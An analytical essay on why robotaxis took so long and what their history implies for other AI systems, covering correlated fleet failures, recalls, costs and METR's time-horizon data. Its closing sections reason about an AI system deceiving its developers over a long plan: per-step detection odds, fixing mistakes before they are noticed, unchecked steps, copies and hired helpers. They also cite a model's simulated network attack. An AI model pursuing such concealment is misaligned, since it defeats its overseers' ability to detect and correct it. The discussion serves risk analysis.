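In December 2025, a fire cut power to much of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and by the company's count they got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation first, and the outage produced a surge of requests. Waiting cars blocked streets. Staff had to retrieve at least 63 by hand, and one emergency vehicle was stuck for 40 minutes, according to HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026).

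Waymo's cars could handle a single dark traffic light, which is common, but during a large power outage the system for helping them couldn't handle hundreds of requests at once. Waymo shut down service during the outage, then said it would give its cars information about power failures so that they could proceed more decisively. It would take another large outage to find out whether that works.

Shared software makes such pile-ups more likely. Suppose one human driver in 50 would misread a certain layout of cones. If their mistakes are independent, seven drivers in a row would all misread it about once in 780 billion times. Now suppose a robotaxi's software misreads one layout in 50. If one car misreads a layout, the next six probably will too. The average number of mistakes is the same in both cases, but the robotaxis' mistakes are clustered.

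For n cars that each fail with probability p, the number of failures has variance

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between any two cars' failures. In Koopman's example of a fleet of 1,000 cars in a blackout, each with a 2% chance of trouble, the average is 20 stuck cars. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation is about 4, so a blackout with 40 stuck cars would be extraordinary. With a correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation is 44. Many blackouts would then cause little trouble, and a few would trap more than a hundred cars.

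Human drivers can also make the same mistake for the same reason, such as fog or a badly placed sign. Five other vehicles passed the Austin school bus on January 12, one of them right behind the Waymo car. But human drivers don't all acquire a new fault on the same day, as self-driving cars can when they receive the same software release.

The same sharing lets a company correct every car within days. No government could retrain thousands of human drivers that quickly.

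| Fault | Cars recalled | When the whole fleet had the remedy | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing school buses | 3,067 | November 17, 2025 | More passings, at least one with a different cause |
| Driving into floods on fast roads | 3,791 | April 20, 2026 (operating limits only) | Final remedy still in development in May |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | June 29, 2026 | 11 entries into closed lanes from October 1 |
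| Losing track of an officer's order | 4,488 | November 6, 2026 | Too recent to judge |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | November 11, 2026 (operating limits only) | No freeway service while Waymo works on a remedy |

Waymo can install a change across its fleet in two weeks or less, but its first changes for school buses and closed lanes weren't enough. The main limit on fixing robotaxis therefore isn't how quickly changes can be installed.

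Companies can reduce the danger of a bad update by trying it on a few cars first. Suppose 100 cars with the new software drive a combined 20,000 miles a day, or 200 miles each. A fault that appears once in 100,000 miles would show up in about five days. One that appears once in 10 million miles would take about 500 days, and companies are unlikely to delay an update that long, especially if it also fixes a known danger.

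## Why did it take so long, and what did it cost?

In November 2017, General Motors told investors it expected a "commercial launch at scale" of self-driving cars in big cities in 2019. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the cars would have no human backup driver, though GM didn't say how many there would be or where. GM's Cruise unit opened driverless rides to the public only in 2022, and in December 2024 GM stopped funding its robotaxi work.

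Other companies' forecasts were wrong too, but they didn't all promise the same thing.

| Forecast | What it promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google, September 2012 | Ordinary people would experience self-driving cars within five years | First invited riders in April 2017, with safety drivers; driverless rides for the general public in October 2020 |
| Tesla, October 2016 | A demonstration drive from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, with nobody touching the wheel | Tesla missed the date |
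| GM, November 2017 | Driverless service at scale in 2019 | Driverless public rides from 2022 until the collision of October 2023 |
| Ford, as of November 2017 | A similar service in 2021 | Ford gave up on its robotaxi partner, Argo AI, in October 2022 |
| Waymo, as of November 2017 | Driverless rides for passengers in Arizona "soon" | Open to the general public in October 2020 |
| Tesla, April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | First robotaxi rides in June 2025, with 10 to 12 cars and supervision on board |

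Google co-founder Sergey Brin made the 2012 forecast at the signing of California's self-driving law, and Musk made both Tesla forecasts. Ford's date comes from Fortune (2017), and Waymo's plan comes from Transport Topics' *General Motors Says Self-Driving Taxi Fleets Coming in 2019*.

Brin's forecast came true if rides with a safety driver count, because Waymo's first invited riders rode in its cars four years and seven months after he made it. Musk's 2019 forecast was wrong even by that standard, since Tesla still had only about 1,300 robotaxis in late 2026, by the count that Kothari cites.

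Dan Ammann, then GM's president, said the company would be ready in 2019 "if we continue on our current rate of change", according to The Drive's *GM Wants to Launch a Full-Scale Autonomous Ride-Sharing Service in 2019*. That assumption was risky because progress slows once engineers have fixed the common failures.

Ammann knew that a good demonstration meant little. He told investors that a commercial launch was perhaps 10,000 times harder than driving a car around the block. A car that crashed every 100 miles would usually complete that drive without crashing, but American drivers have a police-reported crash about once every 500,000 miles.

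Waymo now looks likely to miss its own forecast. It still aims to reach 1 million paid rides a week by the end of 2026, but had only just passed 500,000 in late October, according to TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown* (2026). It then lost its freeway service. At the rate its rides grew between February and October, it would end the year at about 530,000 a week.

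### What the programs spent

| Program | Active | Money | Outcome | Reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's self-driving unit | 2015–2020 | $457 million in 2018 alone, including some other technology projects (Uber's 2019 share prospectus) | Sold to Aurora | Uber was trying to become profitable |
| Argo AI | 2017–2022 | $2.7 billion accounting charge at Ford; Volkswagen's losses are extra | Closed | Ford saw no path to profit |
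| Apple's car project | 2014–2024 | Over $10 billion (press estimate) | Closed without selling a car | Apple gave no public reason |
| Cruise | 2016–2024 under GM | Over $10 billion in operating losses | Merged into GM's driver-assistance work | Time and money needed to grow, and more competition |
| Waymo | Since 2009 | $7.5 billion operating loss in 2025 at the Alphabet division that includes it | Still operating | |

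These figures measure different things, so their sum would be meaningless. An accounting charge records how much less an owner thinks its stake is worth, while an operating loss is a year's costs minus its revenue. The reason given for Uber's sale is an outside interpretation of the company's position at the time.

The published totals seem to conflict even for Cruise alone. Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* cites securities filings showing that GM had invested $2.4 billion, while Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024) puts the figure at more than $10 billion. The smaller figure may leave out money that GM spent on Cruise's running costs. Operating losses are a better guide to what the program cost, regardless of who paid. Silicon UK reports operating losses of over $10 billion since 2016, against less than $500 million in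 revenue.

The best-known estimate for the whole industry comes from Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, who said in October 2022 that companies had invested more than $100 billion in Level 4 driving, according to Ford's *Earnings Call Transcript*. He gave no source or method, and he had an incentive to cite a large number because he was explaining to investors why Ford was pulling out. The estimate is also four years old and leaves out most of Waymo's expansion.

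Waymo's spending is hard to isolate because Alphabet reports it within a division called Other Bets, which also sells internet service. The division lost $7.5 billion in 2025, including a $2.1 billion charge for Waymo employees' pay, based on the estimated value of Waymo's stock, according to Alphabet's *Management’s Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the division lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, compared with a loss of $1.43 billion a year earlier.

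Waymo has also raised money at a higher valuation. In October 2024 it raised a round at a valuation of $45 billion, with $5 billion promised by Alphabet over several years. In February 2026 it announced its next round, of $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion. Alphabet funded the "significant majority" of that round, according to its annual report, although Observer's *Waymo Valued at $126B as Co-CEOs Accelerate Robotaxi Expansion* (2026) names three investment firms as the leaders. The valuation is therefore weaker evidence of outside confidence than the headline suggests.

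In October 2026 Waymo borrowed $5 billion, its first debt. *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’* (Dina, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the interest rate was 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark. That margin alone comes to about $260 million a year, or $10 per ride at the current volume. In early December, Waymo was in early talks about an employee share sale of around $500 million that would value the company at about $140 billion, according to another Bloomberg report, relayed by Reuters in *Waymo serait en pourparlers pour une cession d'actions à ses salariés*.

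### What held the cars back

Waymo's early years in Phoenix help rule out some explanations. Waymo had lidar, detailed maps, a rich parent company, mostly dry weather and a state government that welcomed driverless cars. It still took three and a half years to go from its first invited riders to offering everyone driverless rides. The pandemic interrupted service in 2020, but that accounts for only some months of the wait. The rest was most likely because the software wasn't ready, or because Waymo couldn't yet show that it was.

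Rare situations probably delayed self-driving cars because they make it take longer both to teach the cars to drive and to prove that they are safe. In 2017, Fortune reported that Ammann had named safety as the deciding factor for removing the driver.

Expensive hardware slowed some companies but can't explain the delay across the industry. Waymo's cost per vehicle is roughly two to three times Tesla's, according to a Bloomberg estimate cited in Asianet Newsable's *Alphabet’s Waymo Nearly Triples Valuation In 2 Years With $16B Raise* (2026). Yet Tesla, which has cheaper cars and far more recorded driving, opened its robotaxi service almost five years after Waymo began carrying the general public around Phoenix without human drivers.

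Regulation has delayed service in some places, especially California. But if it had been the main obstacle everywhere, companies would have opened large driverless services in Texas and Arizona by 2019. Some restrictions, such as California's freeway ban, were responses to failures.

Such a ban can still be expensive. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) notes that without freeways, some rides get longer and Waymo may be less competitive on price with Uber and Lyft. The ban affects airport trips most, which Koopman calls "a huge fraction of the value they can unlock" in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026).

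A company can lose its robotaxi service and its owner's trust over an accident so rare that it barely affects the average crash rate. An Uber test car with a safety driver killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, and Uber sold its self-driving unit less than three years later. GM, Cruise's owner, ended the company's robotaxi work 14 months after a Cruise car dragged a woman in San Francisco.

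Cruise made matters worse by how it described the collision. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine for lying about it, according to a headline carried with the Associated Press' *GM to retreat from robotaxis* (2024). GM expected to save more than $1 billion a year by leaving the business, according to S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise’s robo-taxi development*, so the fine was trivial, equal to about four and a half hours of those savings. Losing regulators' trust probably cost Cruise far more than the fine.

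Higher interest rates made distant profits less attractive. A profit of $1 billion expected in ten years is worth $820 million today at an annual rate of 2%, but only $463 million at 8%. American rates rose steeply in 2022, the year Argo closed, so they may have affected Ford's decision. But higher rates can't explain why the companies missed their targets for 2019, 2020 and 2021, when borrowing was cheap.

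### What a ride earns

Ammann predicted in 2017 that one robotaxi could eventually bring in "several hundred thousands of dollars" over its life, compared with the roughly $30,000 GM collected for a car it sold (Sage and Lienert, 2017, *GM plans large-scale launch of self-driving cars in U.S. cities in 2019*). This forecast has held up better than his 2019 launch date. In February 2026, Waymo's roughly 3,000 cars were giving 400,000 rides a week, or about 6,900 a year per car. At an assumed average fare of $20, a car would take in about $139,000 a year and pass $400,000 within three years.

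The costs are the problem. If Waymo gave 500,000 rides a week throughout the third quarter of 2026, or 6.5 million in total, the loss at Other Bets, the Alphabet segment that includes Waymo, would be about $315 per ride. That isn't what Waymo loses on each additional ride, because the total includes losses from other businesses and Waymo's spending on research, new depots and testing in cities where it hasn't opened.

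The cost of remote staff does not explain much of it either. At an assumed $30 an hour, the 1.8 minutes of staff time available per ride in February would cost 90 cents.

Waymo needs many more rides to cover its research and other fixed costs. Suppose it loses $5 billion a year and each additional ride leaves $5 after paying for the car, electricity, cleaning and staff. It would need another billion rides a year to break even, or about 19 million a week, which is 38 times its current volume. If each ride left $10, it would need half as many. Waymo doesn't publish the real margin, so outsiders can't tell how far it is from making a profit.

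Boston Consulting Group expects between 700,000 and 3 million robotaxis worldwide over the next decade, according to Observer. Even the low figure would be an enormous increase. But the range is wide, and the industry's record of predicting progress by a given date gives little reason to trust either figure.

The economics of rides better explain why companies lost patience than why the cars were late. A company that could have run a safe driverless taxi in 2019 would have had good reason to do so, if only to attract investors. Each year of delay added to the total cost and postponed the first profit.

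### Why Argo and Cruise closed

Ford cited both technical and financial reasons for giving up on Argo. Farley told investors that Ford had learned there was "a very long road ahead" and that nobody had found a profitable business model at scale. Doug Field, who led Ford's technology development, said building a robotaxi for dense cities was "harder than putting a man on the moon" (Fortune, 2022). Ford instead put its money into driver assistance, which it could sell sooner.

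Farley also said that Ford wouldn't necessarily have to create the technology itself. He still believed in Level 4, but he seems to have judged that it would arrive too late for Ford to profit from inventing it, and that Ford could buy it from someone else. Fortune, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Volkswagen withdrew after Ford did. Argo's owners stopped funding it because its cars weren't good enough to earn money soon, so it closed.

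Ford's stated reasons don't include a lack of data. That could still have been an underlying cause, since a shortage of rare examples would look like slow progress to an executive, but Ford's public statements don't show whether it was.

Cruise had got further, and at its height ran robotaxi services in San Francisco, Austin, Houston and elsewhere (Wessling, 2024, *GM will no longer fund Cruise's robotaxi development*). Its cars could clearly complete ordinary trips without a driver, but it is less clear whether they could do so safely enough, given the San Francisco collision and the remote help they still needed.

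GM (2024) cited the "considerable time and resources" needed to grow Cruise and rising competition as its reasons. It shifted its focus to Super Cruise, a hands-free driver-assistance system that drivers were already using for over 10 million miles a month in more than 20 models. GM was also scaling back its electric car plans, as Reuters notes, so Cruise was competing for money during a period of cutbacks.

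Unwillingness to pay played a larger part in Cruise's end than in Argo's. GM stopped funding Cruise while Waymo was expanding and the technology looked more achievable than it had in 2022. But Cruise's safety record also made it harder to keep funding, and it had spent much of its last year off the road or testing with people at the wheel.

### One leader and many closures

Waymo's success could mean that its methods work for anyone with enough money, or that success took an owner willing to lose money for far longer than most would. People who study only Waymo can't tell which is true, because they don't see what the programs that shut down would have achieved with more time.

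If ten companies each have a 10% chance of lasting long enough to launch a large service, and their fortunes are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one will make it, even if all ten use the same methods. One company's survival is therefore weak evidence that it did anything special. Luck may have decided which program got the time and money, but it is a much poorer explanation for Waymo having hundreds fewer injury crashes than expected over 271.3 million driverless miles.

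The projects' timelines support the view that patience mattered. Google's project took 11 years to offer driverless rides to the general public, while Uber's unit and Argo each had about five years. Cruise is a partial counterexample, since it opened such rides six years after GM bought it. But Cruise started later, when machine learning was better, and its service lasted less than two years.

Alphabet could also afford to wait. The Other Bets loss in 2025 equaled about 6% of Alphabet's operating income of $129 billion, most of which came from Google's advertising and other established businesses. Waiting may now become harder. On October 29, 2026, Alphabet had its worst day since it went public, losing $482 billion in market value, though Hong reports that analysts blamed its search business, not Waymo. TechCentral.ie reports that Alphabet had also spent $9.1 billion more than its businesses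 generated in the quarter.

The records of closed programs would be the most useful evidence. If Cruise's rate of serious mistakes per mile was falling as fast in 2023 as Waymo's had at a similar stage, more money would probably have been enough. If that rate had leveled off while the fleet kept driving, GM would have been right to doubt that further spending would help. A fair comparison would have to cover similar streets and count mistakes the same way.

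Newer companies provide another test of whether self-driving cars require unusually patient investors. In early 2026 Zoox had only about 50 self-driving vehicles in the United States, according to Observer, and Tesla has since begun driverless service with cheaper cars. Pony.ai and WeRide run driverless taxis without a parent as rich as Alphabet. If several such companies match Waymo's injury rate at a fraction of its cost, the approach works and Waymo paid extra for going first. If their injury rates remain higher until their investors leave, unusual patience will look more like a requirement. A fair comparison needs crash records that cover enough miles, and Tesla's do not yet.

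Waymo's accounts for a single mature city would help answer the financial half of the question. If Phoenix now earns more than it costs to run, including the cars, Waymo's losses come mostly from research and expansion, and other investors could reasonably copy it. If Phoenix still loses money after six years of public driverless rides, Waymo has shown that the cars can drive themselves but not that a driverless service can cover its costs.

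## What does the case show about other AI systems that need much data?

The history of self-driving cars often comes up in arguments about how soon AI could do most kinds of work, or serious harm, without supervision. Sceptics tend to argue like this:

1. Current AI systems need a great many examples to learn a skill.
2. The world keeps producing situations unlike any of those examples.
3. Driving software, which learns this way, coped with ordinary traffic early and then struggled for years with unusual situations.
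4. Most other work is at least as varied as driving.
5. So these systems won't soon become dangerous general agents, meaning software that can pursue almost any goal by itself over many steps.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of deep learning, has argued much the same for a decade. In a 2016 interview he said that driverless cars did well in clear weather in Palo Alto but had trouble with anything new to them, because they rely on memorization while people use common sense. He repeated this in *Face it, self-driving cars still haven’t earned their stripes* in August 2023, a week after California let Cruise and Waymo run around the clock throughout San Francisco. He called it "insane" to expand before anyone had solved the problem of unusual situations, and he expected the same trouble with automated doctors, virtual assistants and home robots.

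Marcus was right about Cruise, whose service ended within three months. Waymo has since grown to 15 cities, and its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The Star reported in August 2026 that they still meet situations they have no set response for. Marcus's argument suggests that such situations would make the cars unsafe, but on average they haven't.

In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, Marcus attributes the trouble with both driverless cars and high-level reasoning to a single weakness in handling outliers. By December 2025 he thought that language models were useful but would probably never deliver the revolution their developers promised, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). He also said that nobody can really align them, or get them to do reliably what people intend, which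 is far from calling them harmless. Unreliable software can do a lot of damage, so the last step of the sceptical argument needs more support than the other steps provide.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has scored his own technology forecasts every year since 2018, is more optimistic about robotaxis. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) thinks Waymo has "a shot at succeeding". In 2018 he predicted that no driverless taxi service would pick people up and drop them off wherever they liked in a major American city before 2032. He now concedes that Waymo's San Francisco service looks and feels like this, eight years early, but he doesn't count it as driverless because people help the cars remotely. He says Level 4 means more than driving with such help, which is a stricter reading than SAE International's.

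He also gives an example of what the cars get wrong. In November 2025 a delivery truck was unloading outside his house on a steep, narrow street, with a nine-foot load sticking out past its side. An empty Waymo car tried to squeeze by three times, and each time he stopped it by standing in its way. It eventually turned around, he thinks on a remote worker's instructions. Trucks, pallets and hills are ordinary, but the car apparently failed to interpret the combination correctly.

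LeCun, who made the comparison with the teenager famous, also accepts that enough engineering can produce a machine that drives. Successful robotaxis would therefore not refute him or Brooks. They doubt that success in one heavily engineered field is much evidence of success in the next.

### The opposite conclusion

The same history supports a more optimistic argument about AI. Cars driven by neural networks that learn from enormous numbers of examples now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. The networks learn inefficiently, so companies spent billions of dollars and many years on them, but the cars still became competent. On this argument, developers who can pay for enough data and computing power should expect to succeed in other fields too.

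This argument depends on how much of the success came from learning. Waymo's cars also have lidar, maps, a checker and remote staff. A company can build all that for driving because every trip involves the same physics and similar traffic laws, but nobody can prepare a map of every task a general agent might take on.

Brooks expects language models to develop as self-driving cars have. He writes that more training doesn't necessarily improve them, whereas restricting them does, and he cites coding assistants as an example of real progress from doing this in a narrow field. If he is right, AI will become reliable one field at a time, with separate engineering for each. That would be slower than the optimistic argument implies, but it wouldn't permanently keep AI out of any field.

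The optimistic argument also includes no date. Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions that executives made about self-driving cars. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true.

### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's driving AI from 2017 to 2022, uses the case to estimate how long AI systems take to develop. He told Patel in October 2025 that a Waymo test car had given him a perfect drive around Palo Alto in around 2014. He thought the technology was very close, but the general public couldn't order such a ride in San Francisco until 2024.

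Karpathy explains the gap as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has its first nine, and each further nine, to 99% and then 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work. If each nine takes work w, reaching a failure rate of f takes w × log₁₀(1/f). Reaching one failure in ten tries therefore takes w, and reaching one in a million takes 6w. Karpathy guessed that Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there.

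The idea that each further nine of reliability takes the same amount of work is a rule of thumb from experience, and it is more optimistic than the scaling results for driving. If failures fall in proportion to data^(−0.3), each further nine, a tenfold cut in failures, takes about 2,000 times as much data as the one before. The work per nine can stay constant only if bigger fleets, better networks and better data selection keep making examples easier to obtain or more useful.

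Karpathy thinks much of software engineering also needs nines of reliability, since one mistake in important code can leak millions of people's Social Security numbers. He says self-driving is nowhere near done, because the cars are few, expensive and dependent on remote staff. He concludes from this that AI will spread gradually.

*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* replies that ten years is still not long, and that a gradual transition ends up in the same place as a sudden one. That seems right, though constant work per nine of reliability means a long wait. Each nine still arrives if somebody keeps funding the work. People who cite Karpathy in support of the sceptical argument can therefore use him to argue that progress will be slow, but not that it will stop.

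### Driving compared with other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, compares the pace of improvement in driving with the pace in other domains. METR tests how much AI models can do by themselves. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time.

In software, contest mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, which were doubling every two to six months. Tesla's supervised driving improved by about one doubling every 20 months. At those rates, a tenfold improvement takes 7 to 20 months in the first three fields and about five and a half years in driving.

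Driving isn't divided into tasks, so METR used the average distance between disengagements, the moments when the person takes over from the software. It converted that distance to time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. The data came from Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines surveys of owners with records from two apps. METR left out software versions with few miles and gave city and highway miles equal weight.

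That gives an average time k between disengagements. If they happen at random, the chance of driving for a time t without one is e^(−t/k). This chance is one half when t = k ln 2, or about 0.69k, so a version that averages an hour between disengagements has a horizon of about 42 minutes.

The result is noisy. METR warns that people may use the software only where they know it works well. If they grow bolder as it improves, they will use it on harder roads, and the measured improvement will be smaller than the real one. A driver may also take over just to choose a parking space. METR sees a bigger problem in the missing data from Waymo, which is probably far ahead of Tesla but doesn't publish what is needed. The 20-month figure therefore covers only one company's supervised product up to mid-2025, and the best driving software may have improved faster or slower.

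Another weakness of the comparison, which matters more for the sceptical argument, is that driving was the only field METR measured in real use. The others were benchmarks, sets of test tasks that are nearly always cheap to run and score. METR expects all benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same field, and finds it plausible that people build them for fields where progress is about to come. Some of the gap between driving and software may therefore come from comparing real use with tests.

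Even so, METR found no field, including driving, in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. This is evidence against the idea that driving software stalled. It is also hard to reconcile with Karpathy's recollection, because at 0.6 doublings a year Tesla would have gained less than one nine in five years. Tesla may have improved faster in the early years, or Karpathy may have been counting something else.

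METR's later measurements mostly use tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In January 2026, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. It estimated a horizon of 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with an uncertainty range of 170 to 729 minutes. Of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest.

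METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* records a correction in March 2026 that affected these estimates. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The models' abilities were beginning to exceed what the test could measure, and METR had seen no sign of the trend slowing.

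### When one success is enough

A time horizon, meaning the task length at which a model fails half the time, would be useless for a driver. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. At an average of 30 miles an hour, a car with that rate completes eight hours of driving without an injury crash about 99.98% of the time.

METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one accurately would require many more tasks, and very short ones. By a rough calculation, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has a 99% horizon of 14 minutes if failures come at random, as in the conversion for driving. The estimate falls to about 5 minutes with the curve that METR fits to its software results and the average slope it found there.

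But many tasks don't need that kind of reliability. A programmer can ask a model for 20 different fixes, run an automatic test on each and keep one that passes. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. For a driver, completing only 10% of trips would be far too low a success rate.

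The same calculation applies to some kinds of harm. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that a model completed a simulated attack on a computer network in 3 of 10 attempts. If the true success rate is 30%, five attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. But ten attempts are too few to measure the rate precisely, and the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. At 7%, the chance of at least one success would be 30% in five attempts and 77% in twenty.

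The doubtful assumption is that attempts are independent, as it was for robotaxis that all run the same software. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its average was near 50%, so if its attempts had been independent, it would almost certainly have solved any of these tasks within twenty tries. Because it always failed at about a third of them, it would have solved about two-thirds at most. In the worst case, a model with a 10% average always solves one task in ten and never solves the others, so twenty attempts are no better than one.

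In the Institute's test, the model succeeded in some attempts at a simulation and failed in others, so more attempts would probably have helped. But it might never get into a different network, however often it tries. Retrying also has to carry little risk. A simulation can restart after each failure, but a failed attempt on a real network may alert its defenders.

### Plans that can't afford a mistake

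The risk of failure also accumulates over the steps of an attack. If a harmful plan has 20 steps, and each has an independent 10% chance of giving the plan away, the plan stays hidden to the end only 12% of the time (0.9^20). For a plan of 1,000 steps to have a 90% chance of staying hidden, the risk at each step could be no more than about one in 9,500. An AI system that had to deceive its developers for months would need reliability closer to a driver's.

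This helps the sceptical argument considerably, but only for harm of this kind. The arithmetic assumes that every mistake is final, but a capable agent might notice and fix some of its mistakes before anyone else noticed them. It also assumes that somebody is checking, and a clumsy plan may survive if nobody checks most of the steps. Running many copies of the plan would help an attacker less than retrying a short task does, because defenders who discovered one copy could then find the others.

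Failure also has more serious consequences when a system acts in the physical world. Karpathy, speaking to Patel, agreed that software should spread faster than cars. He said, figuratively, that work with "bits" is a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world. Brooks says in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that nobody has yet shown, even in a laboratory, a robot that can get around just about any American home. A plan that needs robots would therefore have to wait until robots improve.

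Software can get around this by hiring people to do physical tasks. According to Brooks, Waymo pays gig workers around $20 for small jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open. An AI agent with money could hire people too, though each of them might notice what they were helping with.

### What other AI systems have that the cars lacked

Patel also argued to Karpathy that self-driving companies spent much of the decade on basic perception and common sense, which models trained on huge amounts of text and images now have from the start. Using AI in a new field would then be like taking a finished robotaxi to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy wasn't convinced, because language models still make mistakes and have gaps, and he doesn't think they generalize automatically.

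Waymo's experience fits Karpathy's caution. Its cars have used a vision-language model since at least December 2025, but they were still entering closed freeway lanes in November 2026. The carmakers had to start from nothing, and general pretraining probably spares developers from doing that in each new field. There is little evidence from driving on whether it also shortens the long tail of rare situations.

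Programming has a clearer advantage in scoring, because a computer can check whether a program passes its tests. Developers can therefore train a model through millions of attempts without waiting for real-world examples. METR gives this as a reason why benchmark tasks are easy to improve on. Fast progress on these tasks is limited evidence of broader ability, however, because METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic scoring. Driving can be only partly scored automatically, because a simulator can detect a collision but not a misread traffic break.

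A car also has to respond within a fraction of a second, using a computer that fits on board. A model that writes code or plans a project can run in a data center and take minutes over one decision. Karpathy agreed with Patel that this contrast is roughly right, but expected some time pressure once huge numbers of people use such models for office work. So the limited size of the network a car could carry may partly explain why driving progressed slowly, and sceptics can't assume that other AI systems face the same limit.

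Copying a model also costs less than adding a robotaxi, because the copy needs only computing power, not another car. Brooks answers that even software typically takes 20 years or more to spread, because businesses are slow to change how they work. Linux, a free operating system, dates from 1991, and Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. He thinks a technology needs more than 50 years of wide use to reshape the economy. His argument is strong on jobs and growth but much weaker on danger, since an agent can do harm long before most companies have bought it.

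Law and public opinion also slowed the cars, and Karpathy expects other AI systems to face similar obstacles. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, find this reassuring. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did. They also cite self-driving cars as evidence that unsafe companies tend to lose. Uber and Cruise took more risks than Waymo, and both had to leave the business.

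The example of self-driving cars depends on conditions that other AI systems may not meet. A robotaxi crash happens in public, the car has its owner's name on it, and California can bar it from freeways the same day. Harm done through a computer network can be hard to trace to a particular model or user. The pressures that forced Uber and Cruise out of the self-driving business affect companies that sell a service openly, but have much less effect on someone who misuses a model they have stolen or downloaded for free.
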